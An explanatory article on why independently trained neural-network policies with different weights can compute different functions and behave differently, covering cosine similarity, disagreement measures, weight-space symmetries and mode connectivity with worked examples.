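# Functional diversity among neural-network policies: why solutions with different weights can behave differently at test time

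## What does it mean for two policies to differ?

Functional diversity is the degree to which neural networks give different outputs on the same inputs. It is most interesting among networks that have learned the same task equally well, because they can reach the same training score with very different weights and then act differently when conditions change. Experiments must determine how closely the weights, outputs and resulting actions are related.

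### Networks, policies and training runs

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Its inputs are also numbers, such as the pixel values of a camera image or the angles of a robot's joints. The network multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function and repeats this over several layers to produce its outputs. Once a designer has chosen the layout of the layers, the weights alone determine the output for each input. The weights, written as one list, form the network's weight vector, usually denoted θ (theta). Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs suit the task.

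In OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introductory tutorial on reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions. For the policies discussed here the rule is a network, which maps what the agent observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. An episode is one run of the agent from start to finish. It leaves behind a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions:

τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …)

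Each action changes the state of the world, and with it the next observation. At each step the agent also receives a number, the reward, and the return is the sum of these numbers over the episode:

R(τ) = r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T

An episode's return is the sum of its rewards, so rewards of 1, 0 and 2 give a return of 3. Many training methods shrink later rewards by a fixed factor per step. With a factor of 0.9, the same episode has a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to increase the expected return. Imitation learning, the other common way to train a robot's policy, adjusts them so that the network's actions match recorded human demonstrations.

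Training involves several sources of chance, including the initial weights and the order of the training examples. A computer draws these from a random-number generator that starts from a single number, the seed. Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026), in *GzDRL*, tested the seed's effect on a simulated quadrotor that learned to hover. Five training runs with one seed ended with identical weights and an identical return of 18.43. Five runs with different seeds had an average return of 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27, and their weights differed at every saved point in training. But a fixed seed makes a run repeatable only if nothing else varies. The matching runs depended on a simulator built to remove timing jitter. In a more conventional set-up, where policy and simulator exchange messages through separate software, the delays varied and repeats from the same starting state diverged.

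The seed normally sets the initial weights of a network trained from scratch, but when training starts from pretrained weights, the seed may set only the order of the data and some added noise. Below, "independently trained" means trained on the same task by the same method from different random initial weights.

A policy learns in a training environment and is then used in a test environment. In *Learning a Subspace of Policies for Online Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning*, Gaya, Soulier and Denoyer (2021) compare the gap between the two to the one faced by a learner driver, who practises in one car and in particular weather but is then expected to handle other cars, other roads and rain. In their formal version, the test environment has the same possible states and actions as the training environment, but its physics, starting states or rewards may differ in ways that nobody knows during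 training.

### Weights, function and behaviour

Two policies can differ in their weights, in the function they compute (the outputs they give on the same inputs), or in their behaviour (the states they reach and the actions they take when run).

Suppose two commuters, Anna and Ben, drive from the same street to the same office. Anna navigates by street names and Ben by landmarks, but at each of the town's hundred junctions they would choose the same road to the office. What they have memorised, which corresponds to a policy's weights, differs, but their function is the same. If they would instead choose different roads at one junction across the river, where their commute never takes them, their functions would differ too. Their behaviour would still be the same until something such as roadworks sent them both through that junction.

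Two networks with the same architecture and weights compute the same function, and two policies with the same function behave alike if they start in the same state and the random draws are the same. Neither implication holds in reverse, because policies that behave identically on their usual route may act differently off it, and networks with identical outputs may have different weights.

Equal return does not imply equal behaviour either, because a task may reward several ways of doing it about equally. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) used one standard method to train three policies to make a simulated cheetah run, then started all three from the same position. One began with a small hop, another walked at first, and the third made a medium-sized hop that turned into a larger jump. The method does well on this task, and a table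 of returns would not show these differences in gait.

### A measure for each level

For weights the usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two weight vectors:

cos(θ₁, θ₂) = (θ₁ · θ₂) / (‖θ₁‖ ‖θ₂‖)

The dot product on top multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the results. The bars below stand for a vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The value is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors in opposite directions.

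For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, and each has length √(9 + 16) = 5. The cosine of the angle between them is therefore 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, which gives an angle of about 16 degrees. If (−4, 3) replaces (4, 3), the dot product is −12 + 12 = 0, so the vectors are perpendicular.

Euclidean distance measures how far apart the tips of the two vectors lie:

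‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ = √(sum of the squared differences between entries)

The distance between (3, 4) and (4, 3) is √(1 + 1), or about 1.41. Unlike the distance, the cosine ignores length. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) point in the same direction, so their cosine is 1, but the distance between them is 5.

Suppose now that these pairs are the weights of a very small network, which multiplies its input by the first weight and the result by the second. Both (3, 4) and (4, 3) turn an input x into 12x, so the two weight vectors compute the same function. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, point out that symmetries in full-sized networks also let different weights compute the same function. They find that separately trained networks have nearly perpendicular weight vectors, but because of these symmetries, that finding alone doesn't show that the networks compute different functions.

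To compare functions directly, one feeds both networks the same N inputs and counts. Disagreement is the share of inputs on which their answers differ:

disagreement = (number of inputs xₙ with f(xₙ; θ₁) ≠ f(xₙ; θ₂)) / N

Disagreement ranges from 0, when every answer matches, to 1, when none does. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) caution in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that accurate networks cannot reach 1. Wherever two classifiers disagree, at least one of them is wrong. If each is right on 90 per cent of the inputs, disagreement can be anything from 0, when they make exactly the same mistakes, to 0.2, when they have no mistakes in common. To compare pairs with different accuracy, Fort and colleagues divide disagreement by the error rate of one of the two networks.

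Measured disagreement also depends on the inputs used. Klabunde and colleagues note that low disagreement may mean only that the inputs were easy. Policies tend to differ more on inputs unlike the training data, so a comparison on training data alone may miss the differences that matter in a new environment.

Counting mismatches works for policies that choose from a short list of actions, but not for a policy that sets a motor's torque, because it treats 0.31 and 0.32 as just as different as 0.31 and −5. The natural substitute is the average distance between the two policies' actions or, if they output probabilities, a measure of the difference between their distributions, such as the KL divergence. Both measures also depend on which states are used for the comparison. Hussing and colleagues average over the states that policies from their training method visit, which leaves out differences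 in states that those policies don't reach in the unchanged environment.

Behaviour needs a distance between trajectories. One simple version starts both policies in the same state, lets each run for T steps and adds up the distances between their actions:

D(τ, τ′) = ‖a₀ − a′₀‖ + ‖a₁ − a′₁‖ + … + ‖a_{T−1} − a′_{T−1}‖

The same sum, with states in place of actions, measures how far apart the two bodies or vehicles are over the course of a run. Hussing and colleagues summed an action distance of this kind over runs of 100 steps to check that policies that looked similar state by state also stayed similar over time.

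Disagreement and trajectory distance can differ greatly for the same pair of policies. Anna and Ben would choose different directions at one junction in a hundred, so their disagreement is 0.01, but their trajectory distance is zero because neither of them drives through that junction. If that junction were at the end of their own street, their disagreement would still be 0.01, but they would part at the first turn and make every later choice in different places. A small difference in function can grow because each action determines what the policy observes next.

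Trajectory distance also has weaknesses. A leg that swings forward, back, forward, back (1, −1, 1, −1) and a leg with the same gait one beat later (−1, 1, −1, 1) are at distance 8 after four steps, the largest value possible if actions stay between −1 and 1, yet most observers would call them the same walk. Chance also inflates the distance. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) had a physical robot arm put a ball in a basket and tested twelve trained networks twice each on the same ten arrangements of objects. Two tests of the same network, with the same weights, differed by 2 successes out of 10 on average. A distance between two policies is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much a single policy's behavior varies between runs.

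### Why the difference matters

People usually test one trained network and draw conclusions about the training recipe, which is safe only if other runs of that recipe would have given similar results. One of Cowling's policies was SmolVLA, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. Four copies learned from the same 200 demonstrations, each with a different random seed. When tested in light about half as bright as during the demonstrations, they failed to start moving in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of 10 episodes. Someone who trained only one copy could therefore have reported that the arm always starts or that it rarely does, depending on the seed. In episodes where the arm did move, the data showed no detectable difference in success rate among the copies.

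The demonstrations opened with a few seconds of stillness, which some copies reproduced more strongly than others. This is a more likely explanation than the dim light, because SmolVLA started only slightly more often when Cowling turned the lights up (36 of 50 episodes against 32). All four copies were trained from the same pretrained weights, so data order and noise were enough to make them behave differently. The result comes from one task and ten episodes per copy, and two other kinds of policy in the same study showed no clear effect of the seed, so runs don't always differ this much.

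The same problem affects comparisons between training methods. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of policies that can decline to act, repeats one training objective with three seeds and reports behavioural-dependence scores of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Because the sign changes between seeds, one run would have supported a conclusion that another contradicts. Hussing and colleagues point out that this matters for debugging and safety validation, because if every retraining yields a policy that behaves differently, an apparent improvement may be due to chance.

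But variety among policies can also be useful. Gaya and colleagues imagine a training environment with redundant clues, in which an agent could choose good actions using either of two sets of sensor readings. Ordinary training finds one policy, which may rely on one set. If those sensors become noisy in the test environment, the policy's return collapses, while a second policy that relies on the other set would still work. Someone with both policies can try each for a few episodes in the new environment and keep the better one. Gaya and colleagues call this K-shot adaptation, where K is the number of policies tried. We will call it K-shot selection, because the procedure only chooses among finished policies and doesn't change their weights.

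A second policy helps only if it computes something different and the difference suits the change that actually occurs. Gaya and colleagues look for such policies by training them to have different weights, on the assumption that this will lead to differences in function and then in behaviour. Hussing and colleagues instead try to make all runs behave alike, and they leave open when variety between runs is worth keeping.

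## Do independently trained networks point in different directions?

Independently trained networks usually end up with nearly perpendicular weight vectors, even when nothing in their training pushes them apart. The usual source is a 2019 study by Fort and colleagues, who were trying to explain why deep ensembles work. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained separately on the same task from different random starting weights. Such ensembles did better than more elaborate methods that train one network and then estimate a range of plausible weights around it. Fort and colleagues suspected that separate starts lead to different functions, while the weights around one solution mostly give variants of the same function.

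### Measurements on image classifiers

The experiments used three convolutional networks, which scan an image with small grids of weights called kernels. All three were trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. The small network classified 64 per cent of test images correctly, the medium-sized one 71 per cent, and ResNet20, a deeper design, 90 per cent.

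Fort and colleagues saved checkpoints, which are copies of the weights, at successive points in each training run. Checkpoints from the same run had similar weights and predictions. Networks trained from different starting weights disagreed on many more images, and the cosines between their weight vectors were close to zero. They describe these vectors as "essentially orthogonal" and show the cosines for the small network and ResNet20 as coloured grids, without listing values. They also ran checks on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet (about a million images in 1,000 classes), but the plots for those datasets compare predictions and accuracy, so the paper's direct evidence about angles comes from CIFAR-10 alone.

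To visualize the functions, the researchers joined each checkpoint's class probabilities on the same set of images into one long list. They then used t-SNE to place the lists on a flat map, with similar lists close together. The checkpoints from three runs formed three separate groups. Distances between groups on a t-SNE map are not reliable, so the map mainly illustrates what the disagreement counts had already shown.

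The straight line between two of the trained solutions crosses a loss barrier, a stretch of weights with high error. Fort and colleagues, like earlier researchers, also found a curved path between the solutions along which accuracy stayed almost constant, but the predictions changed along it. Two solutions can therefore belong to one connected region of good weights and still compute different functions.

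### Samples around one solution

Fort and colleagues also took a single trained network and generated variants of it in four ways:

- They moved away from the trained weights in random directions, by various distances.
- They applied dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a network, at various rates.
- They measured how much each weight had fluctuated late in training, then drew a new value for it from a bell curve with the same mean and spread.
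- They found the few directions in which the whole weight vector had varied most late in training, and drew new weight vectors that varied along those directions.

On the t-SNE map, the variants stayed close to the run they came from. Some had weights relatively far from the original's but still gave similar predictions.

Because less accurate networks can disagree more, Fort and colleagues plotted disagreement against accuracy and worked out two idealised limits. Let a\* be the accuracy of the original network, a the accuracy of the other one and C the number of classes. If the two networks make their mistakes independently, their disagreement is

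d = a\*(1 − a) + (1 − a\*)a + (1 − a\*)(1 − a)(C − 2)/(C − 1)

The terms cover the images that only the original gets right, those that only the other network gets right, and those on which both are wrong but give different answers. For two networks with 90 per cent accuracy and ten classes, d is 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.009, or about 0.19. At the other extreme, the second network is just the original with some of its answers changed at random. Then

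d = (C − 1)(a\* − a)/(Ca\* − 1)

which is zero when the accuracies are equal. If the original is right 90 per cent of the time and a variant 85 per cent, the two limits are about 0.23 and 0.06.

Separately trained networks combined accuracy and disagreement better than any of the four kinds of variant, which tended to lose accuracy as they became more different. Like the variants, though, they disagreed less than networks with independent errors would, so they shared more mistakes than chance would produce. The ranking was the same on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the gap between separately trained networks and variants was wider for harder tasks and more powerful networks.

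The gap also widened on unfamiliar inputs. Fort and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers that belong to none of CIFAR-10's ten classes. They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all networks in a group give the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities spread out. It was 0.384 for independent runs and 0.153 for checkpoints from a single run. Among the variants, it was 0.155 for random directions, 0.087 for the method that varies the whole weight vector along a few directions, and 0.034 for the one that redraws each weight separately.

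### What chance alone predicts

The near-zero cosines are less surprising than they may sound, because almost any two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Take two random directions in n dimensions and represent them by vectors of length 1. Turning the whole space doesn't change the angle between them, so we can turn it until the first vector is (1, 0, 0, …, 0). The cosine is then simply the first entry of the second vector. That entry is as likely to be positive as negative, so its mean is 0. The squares of all n entries add up to 1, and no entry is special, so the average square of each is 1/n. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore

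1/√n

Its effect on the angle is easy to tabulate.

| Number of weights | Standard deviation of the cosine | About two-thirds of pairs lie within this angle of 90° |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 5.7° |
| 5,700 | 0.013 | 0.8° |
| 53,000 | 0.004 | 0.25° |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.06° |

Designers give some layers larger starting weights than others, so real starting weights are not quite random directions in this sense. Larger weights count for more in the dot product, which reduces the effective number of dimensions. If 10,000 of a million weights have ten times the spread of the rest, the standard deviation of the cosine rises from 0.001 to about 0.005, and nearly every pair is still within a degree of perpendicular.

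The weight vectors of two untrained networks are thus about as close to perpendicular as those of the trained networks in the 2019 study. A cosine near zero shows only that training did not bring the vectors noticeably closer in direction, not that it led the networks to different solutions.

### Starting weights and training

The final angle depends on both the starting weights and the changes that training makes to them. Write each final weight vector as a start s plus a change u. The dot product of two networks is then

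θ₁ · θ₂ = s₁ · s₂ + s₁ · u₂ + u₁ · s₂ + u₁ · u₂

One run's random start is independent of everything in the other run, so every term containing s₁ or s₂ should be close to zero. Any systematic similarity must come from u₁ · u₂, that is, from training that moves both networks in similar directions.

Even when training changes two networks in similar directions, their starting weights can keep the cosine between their final weights low. Suppose the two starting weight vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Each change has length 0.5 and is perpendicular to both starting vectors, and the two changes have a cosine of 0.3 with each other. The cosine between the final weights is then only 0.3 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.06. If the changes had length 2, it would be 0.24. A near-zero cosine may therefore mean that training moved the networks in unrelated directions, or that it moved them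 in fairly similar directions but not very far. Telling these apart would require comparing the two changes directly, but Fort and colleagues compared only the weights themselves.

In experiments that separated the effects of starting weights and data order, both made predictions vary between runs, but starting weights contributed more. Shuffling the data had a larger effect at high learning rates, where each training step changes the weights more. With the same starting weights and data order, runs on a TPU, a type of chip, always learned the same function, while runs on a graphics processor still did not match exactly.

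*Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) provides more direct evidence that a network's starting point affects its trained weights. The researchers trained 350 small classifiers on the Fakeddit dataset and 560 on Yelp, using data from different periods and several seeds. In a plot of the raw weights, the classifiers grouped by seed. They grouped by period only after the researchers corrected for differences in the order of the hidden units, which can vary between networks that compute the same function.

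In some parts of a network, the initial weights completely determine the direction of the final ones. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) examines Pythia-160M, a small language model with versions trained from different random seeds. A language model stores a row of weights for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Some tokens were so rare that only weight decay, a routine part of training that steadily shrinks all weights, changed their rows. Each of these final rows was therefore the starting row multiplied by a constant. Shrinking a row doesn't change its direction, so the rows for such a token in two versions with different seeds should remain as close to perpendicular as they were at the start.

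### Weights that start out equal

Some weights are exceptions because they don't start at random values. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* finds that 98 of the 148 blocks of weights in Pythia-160M have the same starting values whatever the seed. In the other 50, the distance between the starting weight vectors of two differently seeded versions was about √2 times the length of either vector. This is what we would expect if the vectors were perpendicular and had equal length r, since the squared distance between them would be r² + r² = 2r².

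The 98 fixed blocks make up most of the count but hold well under one per cent of the model's weights. They are biases, which start at 0, and the settings of the normalisation layers, which keep the network's signals within a standard range. These layers multiply each signal by a learned scale, which normally starts at 1.

These scales can strongly affect the angle even though there are few of them. Networks are commonly initialized so that each of a unit's m incoming weights has variance 2/m. The unit's weights then have a total squared length of about 2, even if there are 576 of them. If the unit also has a scale of 1, that one extra number raises the squared length to about 3. In the dot product between two networks, the unit's random weights contribute about 0 and its scales contribute 1 × 1 = 1. Before any training, the cosine is therefore about 1/3, which is an angle of roughly 71 degrees.

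A cosine of 0.3 between two networks may thus result only from including the scales. Fort and colleagues define θ as a network's weights and biases but don't say whether they counted the scales of ResNet20. Comparing networks block by block, or leaving out all weights that start at fixed values, can avoid this problem.

### A case where the cosine is close to 1

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, measured weights and predictions for both separately trained networks and networks that share most of their weights. BatchEnsemble is a cheaper substitute for a deep ensemble. All its members share one table of weights W in each layer, and each member i has a short list of multipliers for the rows, rᵢ, and another for the columns, sᵢ. The member's weight in row p and column q is

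Wᵢ[p, q] = W[p, q] × rᵢ[p] × sᵢ[q]

For a layer with 64 rows and 32 columns, four members need 2,048 + 4 × 96 = 2,432 numbers, compared with 8,192 for four separate tables.

Zamyatin and colleagues trained four-member ensembles on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using both BatchEnsemble and separate training. Each network had hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units and about 53,000 weights. The BatchEnsemble members had pairwise cosines of about 1 and almost never disagreed on ordinary digits, distorted digits or pictures of clothing. The separately trained networks had low cosines and disagreed substantially. The paper shows these results in charts but does not list the values.

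The researchers also trained larger networks, ResNet-18s, on CIFAR-10. For these they report accuracy and Jensen–Shannon divergence, each averaged over five seeds, but no angles.

| Test images | Accuracy, single network | Accuracy, BatchEnsemble | Accuracy, deep ensemble | Divergence, BatchEnsemble | Divergence, deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 93.8% | 95.2% | 0.002 | 0.037 |
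| CIFAR-10, heavily corrupted | 55.8% | 54.7% | 57.5% | 0.008 | 0.176 |
| SVHN house numbers | n/a | n/a | n/a | 0.010 | 0.277 |

BatchEnsemble was about as accurate as a single network, and its members hardly differed even on house numbers, where the separate networks differed most.

It is less clear why the members ended up so alike. Zamyatin and colleagues prove that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small part of the weight combinations open to separate networks, but this restriction still allows members to differ widely. If one member had row multipliers of 1 throughout and another had 1 for half the rows and −1 for the rest, their weights would be roughly perpendicular. The multipliers start as random numbers with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, which gives two members an expected cosine of about 1/1.25² = 0.64. If the final cosines were close to 1, training must have made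 the members more alike.

BatchEnsemble performed better in its developers' experiments, which used wider and deeper networks and longer training. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the discrepancy largely to scale, so members of a larger BatchEnsemble may differ more than these did.

In the MNIST experiment, larger differences in weights came with larger differences in predictions, but the experiment covered only the two extremes. Some of the variants that Fort and colleagues made from one trained network were far from it in weight space but made similar predictions, so a large difference in weights does not always mean a large difference in predictions.

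### Do separate networks share a hidden structure?

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict all this in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*. They analyzed more than 1,200 models and concluded that networks with the same architecture converge to shared low-dimensional subspaces "regardless of initialization". A low-dimensional subspace is the set of all vectors you can build by adding multiples of a few fixed vectors.

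The contradiction disappears once one looks at which vectors they analysed. They did not compare whole weight vectors. They cut each layer into short pieces, such as rows or single kernels, pooled the pieces from all the models and looked for a few patterns that could reproduce most of the variation. Two networks can share all their patterns and still be perpendicular. Suppose that every kernel in networks A and B is a multiple of the pattern (1, 2, 1), and that each network has two kernels. A uses the multiples 1 and 1, and B uses 1 and −1:

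A = (1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1)

B = (1, 2, 1, −1, −2, −1)

The dot product is 6 − 6 = 0, so the two networks' weight vectors are perpendicular, even though their kernels all lie in the same one-dimensional subspace. Their second kernels also have opposite effects. With a million kernels and unrelated multiples, the cosine would again be around 0.001.

The most relevant test in the study uses nine ResNet-50 image classifiers trained from random weights. For each of five networks, Kaushik and colleagues derived the patterns from the other eight and used them to rebuild the one left out. The original networks averaged 81.00 per cent accuracy. The rebuilt ones reached 56.69 per cent with enough patterns to cover 60 per cent of the variation, 77.91 per cent at 80 per cent coverage and 80.85 per cent at 95 per cent.

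This evidence is weaker than it may appear. The pieces were single kernels, and a 3 × 3 kernel has only nine entries, so a few patterns cover much of what is possible. Many kernels in a ResNet-50 are 1 × 1, which leaves nothing to compress. Each rebuilt network also kept its own multiples of the patterns for every kernel. The nine networks had learned different tasks, from recognising faces to reading medical scans, so the test does not compare independent runs on one task. Kaushik and colleagues say this collection is poorly suited to the analysis because it is so small, and they treat the result as a lower bound.

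Most models in their larger collections share a starting point. The 500 Mistral-7B models are sets of small adjustments to one language model. The roughly 500 image classifiers come from a public website, and the names of those listed suggest that many started from the same pretrained network. *Weight Space Should Be a First-Class Generative AI Modality* (2026), a position paper that draws on the claim, calls the discovery "still preliminary".

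Whole weight vectors show much less shared structure. *Latent States in Neural Networks* measured the directions in which its classifiers varied most, after correcting for the order of the hidden units. The top three directions accounted for 11.5 per cent of the variation among the 350 Fakeddit classifiers and 11.1 per cent among the 560 Yelp classifiers. For unrelated weight vectors, the figure would have been roughly 1 per cent or less, so the classifiers did have some structure in common, but almost nine-tenths of the variation lay in other directions.

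Kaushik and colleagues ask whether networks in a shared subspace also inherit the same biases and failure modes. That may happen, but networks A and B above show that shared patterns alone don't guarantee it.

### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

Almost all these measurements come from classifiers and language models. Few studies have directly measured the angle between independently trained policies. Haridevan and colleagues compared the weights of their quadrotor policies only to check whether runs were identical.

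*Agent Embeddings* (2018) comes closer to the question by comparing different networks that have all learned Cart-Pole, a simple game in which the player balances a pole on a moving cart. Its authors believed they were the first to study how similar such networks are in reinforcement learning. They introduced their own distance measure, based on a model trained to compress the policies' weights into short codes, so their results aren't comparable with the cosines above.

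Later work on policy weights has mostly had a different aim. *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces* (2026) describes a line of research that compresses policies into a few numbers so that an agent can search through them more easily. *From Parameters to Behaviors* (2025), part of this line, notes that earlier researchers had suspected a low-dimensional structure among policies but had not described it formally. The policies it collects need not include trained experts, so the collection provides little evidence about the angles between policies that have mastered a task.

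Robotics researchers are more likely to compare policies' behavior than their weights. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies trained with different random seeds learned noticeably different ways to insert a peg into a hole. Some dropped the peg above the hole and grasped it again, which worked in simulation but was prone to failure on a real robot. The researchers therefore trained several policies, added random noise to their actions in simulation and kept the one that succeeded most often. They do not report how far apart the policies' weights were.

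For now, the best guide to the angle between two policies is the calculation for random directions, which depends on the starting weights and not on the task. It suggests that independent policies should also be nearly perpendicular, unless training moves them a long way in similar directions. Policies are often small, however, so the cosine between them varies more by chance. A policy for a simulated cheetah might have 17 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and 6 outputs, about 5,700 weights in all, which gives the cosine a standard deviation of 0.013. A cosine of 0.02 between two such policies would be unremarkable, but 0.3 would need an explanation, such as a shared starting point or a set of weights that all began at 1.

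## What does the angle between two weight vectors fail to show?

Networks with different weights can compute the same function, as in the earlier example of (3, 4) and (4, 3). Two networks can do so even when their weight vectors point in opposite directions. Networks with almost parallel weight vectors can also choose opposite actions.

### One function, many angles

A network with two hidden units is enough to show this. Each unit multiplies the input x by an input weight and applies ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. The network then multiplies each unit's result by an output weight and adds the two products. With input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, −1), it computes

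f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

For x = 3, the first unit gives 3 and the second gives 0, so the output is 3. For x = −3, the first gives 0 and the second gives 3, so the output is −3.

With the input weights listed first, the weight vector is (1, −1, 1, −1). Swapping the two units changes it to (−1, 1, −1, 1). The function is still x, because the order in which the units' outputs are added doesn't matter. But the dot product of the two vectors is −4 and each has length 2, so the cosine of the angle between them is −1.

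The midpoint between these vectors is (0, 0, 0, 0), a network that outputs 0 for every input. At a fraction λ of the way from one vector to the other, the network computes (1 − 2λ)²x, so a quarter of the way along, its output is a quarter of the correct value. The error rises from zero to a peak at the midpoint and then falls back to zero, so there is a loss barrier between two networks that compute the same function. If x were the distance to a target and the output were a motor's speed towards it, the policies at both ends would reach the target, but the midpoint policy would not move.

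Weights can also change in size without affecting the function. Multiplying both input weights by 10 and dividing both output weights by 10 gives (10, −10, 0.1, −0.1), which still computes x. Its cosine with the original vector is 20.2 / (2 × 14.14), or about 0.71. The opposite change gives (0.1, −0.1, 10, −10), which also computes x. The cosine between the two rescaled vectors is 4 / 200.02, or about 0.02, so rescaling alone can make weight vectors for the same function nearly perpendicular.

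### Different functions at almost the same angle

Now suppose a policy has 10,000 weights, each either 1 or −1, and turns right when its output is positive and left when it is negative. In some state, only one unit in the last hidden layer is active, so the output is that unit's signal times its output weight. Flipping the sign of this weight reverses the policy's turn in that state. The dot product of the old and new weight vectors is 9,999 − 1 = 9,998 and both have length 100, so their cosine is 0.9998, an angle of about 1.1 degrees.

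Most single weights affect the output far less than this one. The cosine doesn't reflect that difference, because each weight contributes to it according to size, regardless of its effect on the output.

Two networks can compute different functions even when the cosine between their weight vectors is exactly 1, because the cosine ignores length. Doubling all four weights in the two-unit network gives (2, −2, 2, −2), which computes 4x instead of x. A policy that picks the action with the highest score would still choose the same action, since multiplying every score by 4 leaves the ranking unchanged, but a policy that sets a motor's torque would apply four times as much.

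### Permutation and scaling symmetry

Larger networks have the same two symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the output unchanged for every input. Permutation symmetry comes from the order of the hidden units. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, describe it with matrices. Let the matrix W_ℓ hold the weights of layer ℓ, with one row per unit, and let b_ℓ hold the constants that the units add. If P is a matrix that reorders the units, the new weights are

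W′_ℓ = P W_ℓ, b′_ℓ = P b_ℓ, W′_{ℓ+1} = W_{ℓ+1} Pᵀ

P reorders the rows of one layer, and Pᵀ reorders the columns of the next layer to match, so each weight in that next layer still multiplies the same signal as before.

The n units in a layer can be ordered in n! ways, and each order gives an equivalent network. Ainsworth and colleagues count about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent versions of a network with three layers of 512 units. Even a small control policy with two hidden layers of 64 units has (64!)², or about 10¹⁷⁸. The weight vectors of these versions have the same length but point in different directions.

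Scaling symmetry arises because ReLU(az) = a ReLU(z) for any positive a. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a and dividing its outgoing weights by a therefore leaves the network's function unchanged, and each unit can have its own factor. *Deep Networks on Toroids* (Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues, 2022) removes this freedom by rescaling every hidden unit's incoming weights to length 1 and adjusting the next layer to compensate. Tanh units have a simpler symmetry. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged.

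Spare units allow further weight changes that leave the network's output the same. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) list several in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, such as replacing one unit with copies that together make the same contribution, or adding units whose contributions cancel.

### Reordering units before comparing them

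Which unit ends up with which role depends on the seed, so a comparison of raw weights mostly pairs up unrelated units. Researchers began to correct for this while studying the paths between trained networks. Mode connectivity is the name for the curved low-loss paths that Fort and colleagues, among others, found between solutions. According to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026), two studies from 2018 introduced the idea, and attention soon shifted to straight lines. Along a straight line the barrier is

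barrier = max over λ of L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B))

where L is the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, and λ runs from 0 to 1. Two networks are linearly mode connected if this barrier is close to zero.

In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most solutions found by ordinary training would have no barrier between them if one first put their units in the right order. Ainsworth and colleagues tested this idea with three ways of finding that order:

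- Activation matching runs both networks on the same inputs and pairs the units that respond most alike.
- Weight matching pairs units with similar weights and needs no data.
- Straight-through estimation uses training to search for an order that lowers the loss at the midpoint. It gave the best results but was by far the slowest.

Weight matching in effect searches for the order of hidden units that gives the highest cosine between two networks' weight vectors. Reordering doesn't change the length of a weight vector, so the order that minimises the distance between the two vectors also maximises their dot product and cosine. Finding the best order is impractical for deep networks, so the algorithm improves one layer at a time until nothing changes, which usually takes seconds to minutes.

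All three methods removed the barrier between networks trained on handwritten digits. Weight matching also removed it between ResNet20s trained on CIFAR-10, but only when the networks were much wider than usual. The barrier fell by 67 per cent on ImageNet.

Other groups have found larger barriers. In *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin*, Franke, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) saw a much bigger drop in performance after merging than Ainsworth and colleagues had reported. Pittorino and colleagues corrected for both scaling and order and still found about 20 per cent training error on the straight line between two solutions of VGG16, a large image classifier, even though they had chosen solutions that were unusually tolerant of small changes to their weights. A path with a single bend had a barrier below 0.1 per cent, so good weights connected the two networks, but not along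 the straight line.

The meaning of the remaining barriers in narrow networks is unclear. Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022), in *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, could not find an order of the neurons that removed them, and suggest that the solutions differ by more than neuron order. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that the search may have missed a suitable order, since there are far too many to check.

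A barrier can also be a side effect of averaging. If two matched units have signals with equal variance and a correlation of 0.4, the average of the signals has only 70 per cent of that variance, and the signal can fade over many layers. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) describes a repair that Jordan and colleagues proposed in 2022, which renormalises the signals in the merged network. A barrier that disappears after this repair is weak evidence about whether the two original functions differed.

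More recent work has extended alignment to other designs. According to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), networks along a straight line between two raw weight vectors typically perform poorly, but often perform well after a correction for symmetries. In 2025, Theus and colleagues showed that such a correction can work for transformers, the design behind most language models, using a broader class of symmetries than reordering. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports similar results for networks that divide work among several subnetworks, after matching those subnetworks too.

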